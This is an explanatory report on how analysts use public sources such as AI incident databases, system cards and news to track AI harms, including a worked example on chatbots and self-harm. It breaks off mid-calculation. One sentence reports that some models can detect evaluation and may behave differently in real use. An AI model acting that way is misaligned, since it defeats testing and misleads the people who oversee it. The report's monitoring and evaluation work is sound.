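# Public sources for monitoring AI risk, and how analysts judge them

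## What does AI risk monitoring try to find out, and from which sources?

AI risk monitoring means continually gathering and judging evidence about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or could cause. Government offices, banks, consultants, researchers and campaign groups all do some of it. Most cannot inspect the systems or the records of the companies that run them, so they work from public material: news reports, collections of past failures, developers' safety reports, published tests, research papers, legal filings and standards.

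A typical question is whether chatbots did more harm to people in distress in 2025 than in 2024. In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined a version of this question by asking how many people in the United States who use conversational AI for emotional support receive replies that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a calendar year. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that its editors build mainly from news reports, and found two clear matches for 2024 and 17 for 2025. Two cases are too few to support a trend, so they also searched the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and found eight matches for 2024 and 55 for 2025. Their range for the number of people harmed in the OECD records rose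 from 9–17 in 2024 to between 100,000 and a million in 2025. That increase is too large to treat as a count of injuries. Some of the 2025 stories probably included estimates for a whole user base, and Mengesha and colleagues attribute the small number of 2024 records partly to limited awareness at the time.

Company figures fill part of the gap. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Mengesha and colleagues put at more than 1.2 million people. The figure does not measure how many people a chatbot made worse, and there is no equivalent figure for 2024. OpenAI also says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare.

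The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related replies that followed OpenAI's rules in its tests rose from 77% to 91% after an update. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Analysts therefore can't estimate the number of bad replies by multiplying the 9% failure rate on hard cases by the number of real conversations.

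The number of people at risk is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues found no survey that asked directly about emotional support, so in the April 2026 version of their paper they used Pew Research Center data on people who use ChatGPT to learn new things or for entertainment, a fairly distant stand-in. The public record therefore supports the claim that reports of this kind of harm rose between 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't establish how much the harm itself rose or whether the average user faced more danger.

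### Incidents, hazards, exposure and risk

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) starts from the difference between actual and potential harm. In the OECD's wording, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms on its list are:

- injury or damage to people's health
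- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property
- damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment

An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. For example, a chatbot giving a dangerous answer to a tester is a hazard, but it would be an incident if the answer went to someone who then acted on it. Databases differ in how they treat near misses and unproven allegations of harm.

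Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is harm divided by exposure. Suppose a service gives 50 harmful replies in 10 million conversations one year and 80 in 20 million the next. Harm has risen by 60%, but the harm rate has fallen from five to four per million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues use "hazard" to mean the harm rate, whereas the OECD uses it to mean a potential danger. The rest of this report uses the OECD's definition.

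Risk is broader than all of these. It combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and includes harms that have never happened. Incident records cover only risks that have materialised at least once, a group that Mengesha and colleagues call "a small and lagging subset" of all risks.

### Watching deployed systems and testing new ones

Developers commonly test a model before they release it. These tests can show, before anyone gets hurt, what the model is able to do and how its safeguards respond to known kinds of misuse, but they cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give several reasons: test environments are controlled, a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may therefore behave differently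 in real use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add that other people connect models to new tools after release, which can extend what the models do in ways that are hard to predict.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, for example, describes two kinds of failure in ChatGPT's safeguards. The safeguards could break down in long conversations, and some content that should have been blocked got through because an automated filter underestimated its severity. A test made of short exchanges could easily miss the first kind.

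Monitoring after release can also miss harms, since it depends on somebody noticing them and telling others. Stein and colleagues divide the information it needs into three parts: where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects and incidents follow. Outsiders have some access to the last part and very little to the other two. Tests may be the only evidence on a question about the future, such as whether the next model could help an attacker, but they are at best a supplement on the question about people in distress.

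### The kinds of source

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave or fail. An incident database is a public collection of AI incidents, usually built from news reports. The speeds in the table are typical, and individual documents vary a good deal.

| Kind of source | What it covers | Who writes it | How fast it appears | Main bias |
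|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Events | Editors or automated systems, mostly from news reports | Days to months after the first report | Selection: acute, dramatic and English-language harms |
| Press | Events, and some leaked or disclosed details of safeguards | Journalists | Hours to days; investigations take months | Selection: novelty, and victims who speak out |
| Social media | Events, often at first hand and unverified | Users, victims, researchers, company staff | Minutes to days | Selection: whatever spreads; fabricated posts are also common |
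| Legally required reports | Events above a threshold set by law | Developers and operators | Days to months; some never become public | Interest: the filer describes its own failure. Narrow legal definitions also exclude events |
| System cards | Abilities and safeguards | The developer | Usually at release | Interest: the developer chooses the tests and the wording |
| Red-team results | Abilities, and the ways safeguards fail under attack | Developers, contractors, public institutes, independent testers | Around release or months later | Selection of scenarios; interest where the developer controls publication |
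| Research papers | Abilities and safeguards, sometimes events and use | Academics and company researchers | Weeks for preprints, a year or more for journals | Selection: striking results; the models may be out of date |
| Standards | Definitions and recommended procedures | Committees of experts, officials and companies | Years | Interest: members negotiate terms that bind them |

Standards belong among the sources because a count means little until people agree on what to count. That agreement comes slowly. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the discussion behind the incident and hazard definitions took more than 18 months.

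None of the eight kinds regularly covers exposure. A company may publish its number of weekly users, and a survey may ask people what they use chatbots for, but the firms that run the services keep the detailed records. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request some of these records, such as the volume of use by economic sector and the purpose of users' requests (for example, screening job applicants or therapy). They also note that firms resist because competitors could use the same figures to find gaps in the market.

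### Selection bias and interest bias

Selection bias distorts a source when some events are more likely than others to enter it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, an American chatbot produces a shocking output, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. This event will almost certainly reach an incident database. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The second case may have harmed far more people, but an analyst who counts database entries will conclude that chatbots are the problem.

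Interest bias arises because a source's author gains or loses by its contents. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update had cut undesired replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by about 65%. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reported this internal figure alongside a 52% drop in problematic answers on difficult test cases that independent clinicians reviewed. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure exaggeration. But OpenAI decided what counted as an undesired reply, which older model to compare with and which results to publish. A publisher can also choose how to express a result. For example, a rise in rule-following replies from 77% to 91% can be reported as a gain of 14 percentage points or as a fall of about 60% in replies that break the rules.

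Civil society groups, like companies, can have a stake in what they publish. Those that Mengesha and colleagues consulted thought that evidence of rising harm would make their advocacy more persuasive. That gives them a good reason to want the evidence, and gives analysts a reason to check it as carefully as a developer's claim of success. The two biases can also combine. Stein and colleagues point out that when reporting is voluntary, some companies tell governments more than others do. A candid company can then look more dangerous than a silent one.

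### Why a source and its claims need separate judgments

Source reliability is how much trust a source has earned in general. Claim credibility is how well one claim is supported, whoever makes it. Analysts judge the two separately because one author can make both strong and weak claims in the same document.

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, for example, included both the 65% improvement, which makes the company look good, and the 0.15% figure, which implies that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent while using its product. Readers who accept or reject both figures based only on whether they trust OpenAI have not examined either claim. OpenAI had little to gain by inflating the number of users in danger, so the 0.15% figure deserves more weight as a rough minimum than the 65% figure does as a measure of progress. However, OpenAI also stressed that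 such conversations are rare, and a small percentage suits that message. Only OpenAI has the conversation records, so no outsider could check either number.

A reliable source can also report a false claim. When a careful newspaper reports an allegation in a lawsuit, its record of accuracy is good evidence that the plaintiff made the allegation but almost no evidence that the allegation is true. Formal grading scales therefore rate the source and the claim separately.

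### Who uses monitoring, and what they lack

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, by interview or in writing. They came from consulting, finance, government, civil society, academia, technical testing, healthcare, media and technology. Most described a patchwork of news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, from which they cannot tell whether a given type of incident is becoming more common. Compliance teams in finance relied on news links that colleagues passed around. A government risk adviser said that even a lower bound, a figure the true value cannot fall below, would help with risk assessments. The method was less useful to people who test models or study possible threats before release, because they set their priorities by what new models can do.

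In a later survey of 44 people, 34 gave the highest of five ratings to their need to stay up to date with AI risk and harm to do their jobs. Twenty-nine gave the highest rating to the need for better ways of estimating how incident types change over time, and 42 said they would use a dashboard of results if they could trust it.

These numbers show demand among people already close to the subject, but probably not beyond them. Of the 44 respondents, 29 had also taken part in the consultations, so the two sets of results are not independent. The paper credits one author with recruitment but does not explain how he found the participants, and those consulted heard about the project's aims before they judged its usefulness. The paper also lists tracking which risks are rising or falling among the tasks respondents found hardest, yet 23 of the 44 rated it 4 or 5 on the printed scale, where 5 means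 "very easy". Reversed labels would explain the contradiction, but the paper includes no correction.

Rao and colleagues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached similar findings by a different method. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, and Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, covers evidence only up to mid-2025. It lists difficulties that practitioners raised but does not estimate how common or serious each one is.

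Many of those difficulties concern missing information. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the companies that build it into their products pass that information on. Employers do not always know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and there may be no central record of its use. More openness would also create problems, since activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share.

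Incentives make the shortage worse. Workshop participants complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. One observed that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage". Rao and colleagues also point to harm spread across thousands of people, which may be invisible in any single case and so never become a news story. Events that do make the news must still meet a database's criteria, and the report cites Agarwal and Nene, who found that each incident database applies its own.

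## How do incident databases decide what to record?

Incident databases differ in their criteria, where they get reports and how they merge several reports into one incident. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed all three in 2024, along with two more specialised collections. According to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, such databases relied mainly on citizens for reports, volunteers for data entry and irregular donations for funding. AIM fits that description least because it uses an automated news feed.

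### AIID: volunteers and human editors

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database (AIID) on aviation safety databases, hoping that developers would learn from one another's failures. Airlines in the United States must report accidents to a regulator, but AI developers had no such duty, so AIID's first entries came from Google searches. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant searched for keywords taken from links that earlier collectors had gathered, read the promising results on the first three pages, and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. An event was therefore included only if reports of it ranked well on Google, and AIID advises readers to treat its contents as "public incidents" and not as everything known to have gone wrong.

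Today anyone can submit a report through a web form. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 5,866 submissions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a workshop version of their study of incident trajectories. Named contributors, 123 in total, sent in 4,932 of them, and the other 934 were anonymous. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Contributors mostly come across an article in their ordinary reading and pass it on, though some set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages.

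Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed a March 2025 copy of AIID and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had contributed one. The most active submitters were current or former AIID editors. AIID's coverage therefore depends a good deal on what a few people read.

An editor reviews each submission against AIID's definition of an incident, which is "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. Because the harm need only be "alleged", AIID accepts unproven accusations if the contributor makes a plausible argument that harm occurred. The definition also covers close calls, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which would normally be hazards under the OECD's definitions. AIID has a separate category, "issues", for harm that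 has yet to occur or be detected.

Editors first enter a source as a report, then either attach it to an existing incident or create a new incident. Under the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, a later source about the same event usually counts as another report, not a new incident. The copy that Richards and colleagues used had 4,743 reports for 962 incidents, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

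It can be difficult to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on experience editing the database (AIID), discusses the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, and the harm had no clear end, since many children went into foster care. AIID has one entry for the scandal, although an editor could reasonably have treated each family as a separate incident.

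A simple total of AIID incidents gives equal weight to entries that differ greatly in scale. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but AIID also has a single entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. A chatbot with millions of users may make the same mistake thousands of times, and AIID's editors have proposed listing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. They also accept cases in which the alleged victim is society as a whole, such as a claim that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result.

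### AIM: language models and a four-day window

AIM has no volunteers, although the OECD is developing an open submission process. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out a pipeline that has run daily since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
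2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events whose summaries seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary suggested an incident. If no article describes either, the event drops out.
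4. OpenAI's o3-mini writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
5. The software compares the new summary with existing ones, using a numerical measure of textual similarity, and picks out the ten closest. The o3-mini model then judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

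The OECD does not independently verify the news stories. It gives two figures on the same page for how many incidents and hazards the pipeline produces, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day. AIM's growth during 2026 works out at more than 20 a day, which fits the higher figure better, although some of that growth may come from additions to older years.

Before November 2024, AIM used conventional machine learning to select its entries, and the OECD is still re-labelling the older material with the new method. This affects comparisons between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues made one for chatbots and self-harm, and part of the rise they found in AIM could come from the change in selection method.

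The models apply the label "hazard" broadly. On 19 October 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a planned data centre in Nova Scotia, a YouTube feature that might reduce creators' income, a warning from Elon Musk and other executives about superintelligence, and Microsoft's launch of a security product. Each involves some conceivable future harm, but an analyst counting how often AI systems nearly hurt someone would have to exclude all four.

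AIM prints a machine-written reason beside each label, which makes some errors easy to spot. It labelled a US ban on DeepSeek's products in federal agencies a hazard, with the explanation that no harm had yet occurred, but its summary of the ban mentions "realized economic harm" from a fall in share prices. On the same day, AIM logged a copyright lawsuit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic as an incident, citing the lawsuit itself as evidence that harm had occurred. The lawsuit would fit AIID's definition, which covers alleged harm, but the OECD's own definition requires that the system actually led to harm.

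### How one event becomes three

AIM adds new articles to an event for four days after the event first appears. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage and acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist. A local news outlet runs a short story on day 1, a newspaper publishes a longer article on day 6, and further coverage follows on day 40, when the cyclist sues the manufacturer.

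| Day | Article | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local story about the collision | New incident | New incident |
| 6 | Newspaper article on robots and pavements | Second report on the same incident | Outside the window: probably a second incident |
| 40 | Story about the lawsuit | Third report on the same incident | Outside the window: probably a third incident |

AIM's similarity check could still attach the later articles to the first entry. It has a fair chance of matching the day 6 story if that story retells the collision in detail. A summary of the lawsuit would be mainly about negligence and damages, so it would look less like the original. If the collision happened in December and the check missed the lawsuit, the lawsuit would appear under the following year, and each year would seem to have had an accident.

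Composite stories also distort the count. These articles cover several cases or describe a general pattern, as a police warning about deepfake scams does. They don't correspond to a single event, but they can report enough harm to pass a filter.

Composite stories and duplicates can greatly inflate the number of matches. In the workshop version of their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matches in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its 12 matches for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories. Two of the composite stories raised the estimated number of harmful replies from a handful to between 10,000 and 110,000.

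Human editors reduce duplicates more reliably than they remove composites, which are reports that merge several cases into one story. An AIID editor can recognise a lawsuit about an old accident, but has to make a judgment when a newspaper combines a dozen cases and gives too little detail to separate them.

### Why the totals differ, and what a merged set contains

In spring 2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 20 October AIM's list had grown to about 18,489 entries of both kinds. In spring AIM held about six times as many incidents as AIID, but it did not cover six times as much harm. Some of the difference is real extra coverage, because software can screen 1,000 events a day and volunteers cannot. The rest comes from split events, composite stories and AIID's practice of grouping closely related cases under one heading.

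AIAAIC's method is similar to AIID's. Richards and colleagues describe both as collections of public reports, mainly from news and trade media, to which anyone can submit a case for editorial review. AIAAIC's name, which refers to algorithms and controversies, suggests a wider scope, since a controversy over an algorithm need not involve an injury or even a system that everyone would call AI. It has also recorded less detail. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak compared the databases' fields and found that AIID had start and end dates, while AIAAIC had only a year. With only the year, a researcher has trouble telling whether two similar stories describe the same event.

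Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, nevertheless merged copies of all three databases from early September 2026 to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. Since AIM mixes incidents with other material, they first screened its records to check that an AI system had contributed to actual harm. They then grouped the records from all three sources into incidents, following AIID's practice of counting an ongoing episode once, together with any later lawsuits and investigations. The robot collision would therefore be one incident.

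The result was 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together account for 2,872 of them, and AIM adds 6,129 that the other two lack. Those 6,129 are about a third fewer than the incidents AIM listed in the spring, even though AIM kept growing over the summer. The difference consists of records that failed the screening, duplicates within AIM and events already in AIID or AIAAIC, so it isn't a direct estimate of AIM's error rate.

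Two language models did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident for the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose and which organisations provided or deployed the system. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a fixed 10% sample. Allmendinger and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

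κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, two coders who agree on 90% of items score 0.8. Opus 5.5 and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents. Across three runs, agreement between the two models was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk and 0.86–0.92 for the provider, but only 0.66–0.84 for the deployer, the organisation that used the system.

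These are good scores, particularly the one against a human. The agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because one company built both and they may make the same mistakes. The scores also cover only the labels on incidents, whereas the total of 9,001 depends on the earlier screening and grouping, which the models also did. Wrongly merging two incidents would lower the count without affecting how well two coders agreed on the type of harm.

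Good labelling can't supply facts that the news stories left out. In the merged set, 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use of AI are recorded without the name of any organisation that provided or deployed the system. In TIME magazine's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton gives the example of reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram, which name Meta but not the tools the scammers used.

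### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have built a system that automatically classifies incidents in AIID. Such a system is needed because human classification is far from complete. AIID has long hosted two detailed schemes, one for kinds of harm and another for technical causes of failure. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that annotators had applied the first to 214 incidents and the second to 188, out of more than 750. Annotators also disagreed, even after several rounds of clearer definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

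The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the incidents in AIID. The model reads the raw reports on each incident and classifies it by features of its cause and by domain, such as malicious actors or discrimination and toxicity. It also scores severity across ten categories of harm and lists possible causes, according to the Repository. Users can then search for, say, every incident in which a malicious actor caused severe harm, which is hard to do in AIID itself. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told Booth that patterns are hard to see in AIID because it covers everything from driverless cars to chatbots without a comprehensive structure.

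The tracker makes AIID easier to search, but it doesn't find new incidents. The model can only classify stories that someone submitted, and if a story was wrong about the cause, the classification probably will be too. Booth reported in January 2026 that the method had yet to be fully validated. As a useful safeguard, annotators in one of the older human schemes mark whether each technical cause is known or only possible and record the passage that supports it.

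### What an event must pass through to be included

All these databases are at the end of a long chain. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel with six stages:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
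- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition.

A fatal crash involving a driverless car has a high chance of being recorded. The harm is obvious, the car's involvement is hard to dispute, and a regulator investigates and creates a public record. A discrimination claim against an automated hiring system has a moderate chance. The applicant knows about the rejection but may never learn that software made the decision, and the case might become public only if it goes to court. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes has a low chance, because the case can drop out at almost every stage between the harm and a database entry.

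Losses compound from one stage to the next. As an illustration, if the six stages were independent and an event had a 90% chance of passing each one, its chance of reaching the database would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. With a 50% chance at each stage, it would be less than 2%. Two equally common kinds of harm could therefore appear in a database at a ratio of more than 30 to one.

Editors and programmers control only the last two stages. AIID can recruit more volunteers and AIM can add more outlets, but neither can record a harm that its victims never connected with AI, or one that a company kept private for commercial or legal reasons. Improving capture also tends to help most with events that already get plenty of news coverage. The two databases probably share many sources, so finding an event in both is only weak evidence that it was important and doesn't show that two people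 checked it independently.

### Reporting lag and news outlets

Some incidents enter a database long after they happen. The AI Incident Database (AIID) charts its reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. This excludes the time a submitter and an editor then take to add the incident. If a system harms someone in November, a newspaper reports it in February and a volunteer submits the article in April, the official lag is three months, but a person who searches AIID in March will find nothing. The chart also omits harms that the press has not yet reported, so it makes reporting look faster than it is.

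Measuring a lag also requires a starting date, which many records lack. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For the others, they used the date under which the database had filed the case. When they knew only the month or year, they used its first day, which would exaggerate any lag calculated from it. Slow harms such as the Dutch benefits scandal may have no single starting date.

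The figures for past years keep changing because incidents are added late. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts AIID's figures and notes that they may differ from the latest ones on AIID's own site for this reason. The most recent year is usually the least complete. Anyone who quotes an annual count should therefore give the date of the copy they used, and anyone comparing two years should ideally allow each the same amount of time for late additions.

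AIID also charts its sources, sizing each website by the number of reports it has supplied. Paeth and colleagues counted more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains in 2024, fewer than three per domain on average. This suggests that no single newsroom determines what AIID contains, but the websites can still share a language, a region and criteria for what is newsworthy, and many will have covered the same event. AIM picks its outlets by their ranking in each country. This should improve the geographical balance of its summaries, but it favours large publications over local or specialist ones.

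### The editors' case for using news

AIID's editors know about these gaps but still defend using news. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some AI harms and contributors submit only some of that coverage, so the database captures "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". He considers news one of the best public sources available for now, and thinks that people can't fix failures they don't track. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities, so the alternative to an incomplete public record would often be no public record.

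Paeth and colleagues add that better access would not remove all uncertainty. A developer's logs can be incomplete, and in many cases nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Aviation and cybersecurity have useful reporting systems despite similar difficulties, which is a good reason not to wait for perfect data. But news reports still shouldn't be treated as equivalent to an accident investigation, because an AIID editor usually has only the articles and no equivalent of the wreckage that air-crash investigators can examine.

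Several researchers have criticised AIID for relying on news reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. AIID tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had received one. They accept that AIID has fallen short of its original purpose, but argue that it is valuable for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react when something goes wrong. News is a much better source for that, because journalists record the public reaction.

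Mengesha and colleagues argue that the databases can also provide a minimum estimate of harm. So many incidents go unreported that even a database that counts some twice is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for common harms that seldom make the news, such as unfair credit decisions, but much less so for rare and conspicuous ones. If journalists report nearly every fatal crash of a driverless car, too few cases are missing to offset the duplicates, and the database could list more crashes than occurred. For a dependable minimum, someone has to read the entries, remove duplicates and composite stories, and set aside unsubstantiated allegations.

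## Does a rising incident count mean rising harm?

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), charts the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for each year since 2012. The yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and rose 55% to 362 in 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the 2024 rise at 56.4%.

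Both editions give 233 incidents for 2024, even though AIID keeps adding older incidents, so each year's total seems to have been counted soon after that year ended. This makes the comparison fairer than most. The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, also shows growth, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. But both databases depend on news stories, so their counts would also rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

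The index includes a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, that doesn't depend on the press. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents were no more widespread, but they seem to have become more frequent at affected companies. The survey only counts incidents that companies noticed and were willing to admit.

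### What a count is made of

Three quantities multiply together to give the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Here is a made-up example for a single AI service:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 300 million | tripled |
| Harm rate | 10 per million uses | 5 per million uses | halved |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | up 50% |
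| Share recorded | 1% | 2% | doubled |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | tripled |

Each use of the service became half as dangerous, but total harm grew by half because people used the service so much more. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the service had become three times as dangerous, because the count would also rise from 10 to 30 if the harm rate tripled while exposure and the share recorded stayed constant.

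AIID's total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025, but the harm rate could have risen or fallen, depending on how much exposure grew. Assuming the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the harm rate fell by almost half if exposure tripled (1.55 / 3 = 0.52) and rose by 29% if exposure grew by 20% (1.55 / 1.2 = 1.29).

The formula also works only if each entry stands for one real harm. Duplicates and false allegations, like better recording, can raise the count when harm hasn't risen. The formula is hard to apply to a whole database, because miles driven by automated cars can't sensibly be added to conversations with chatbots. An analyst has to choose one kind of harm and find the exposure for it.

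### A method for narrower questions

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for doing this with public data. The analyst starts by writing a monitoring question with four parts, which they abbreviate as SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over

Mengesha and colleagues put the question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They adapted the idea from evidence-based medicine, where researchers define the patient, treatment, comparison and outcome before they look for studies. A vague question lets an analyst decide case by case what counts, while a written definition makes those decisions visible. A question can also be too narrow. One about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would fully match few incidents but partly match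 many others involving adults or attempts. Mengesha and colleagues take a large number of partial matches as a sign that the question needs widening.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. There are four tiers of evidence, and the analyst uses the best one available:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source gives the number, as crash filings do for automated vehicles.
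2. **Proxies.** No single source is complete, so the analyst combines partial ones, such as census data on age and a survey of how many people receive scam calls. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm.
3. **Expert judgment.** Public data can't support even a rough estimate, so specialists suggest a plausible range.
4. **Abstention.** The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, so the analyst gives no estimate.

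Analysts can be only as confident in the result as they are in the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates. An exact count of injuries is therefore of limited use if the number of people who used the product is a poor guess. An analyst who declines to give an estimate shows policymakers which data to ask for and avoids treating an absence of reports as an absence of harm.

Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and places the result in one of four categories:

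| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

If the analyst can't establish either trend, they label the question "unclassifiable". The labels leave out the size of the harm. The made-up service above would be "mitigating" even though it harmed 500 more people in the second year, so anyone who quotes a label should quote the estimates with it.

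### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example in the workshop version of the study is US users seeking support from a conversational AI system about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

Without the safety tests, composite stories and duplicates, the AIID database had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The same exclusions cut the AIM database's matches from eight to one for 2024 and from 77 to three for 2025. AIM's remaining cases involved one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Under the program's rules, it should not report a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, so AIID's 2024 total is too small. The databases contribute little here because a harmful reply in a private conversation rarely becomes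 news unless somebody is injured or dies.

No authoritative source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues moved to proxies. Their most important figure is the 0.15% of weekly users from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024. About 18% were in the United States, which gives 25 million.
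2. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up gives about 34 million US users across all services. The equivalent figure for December 2025 is 243 million.
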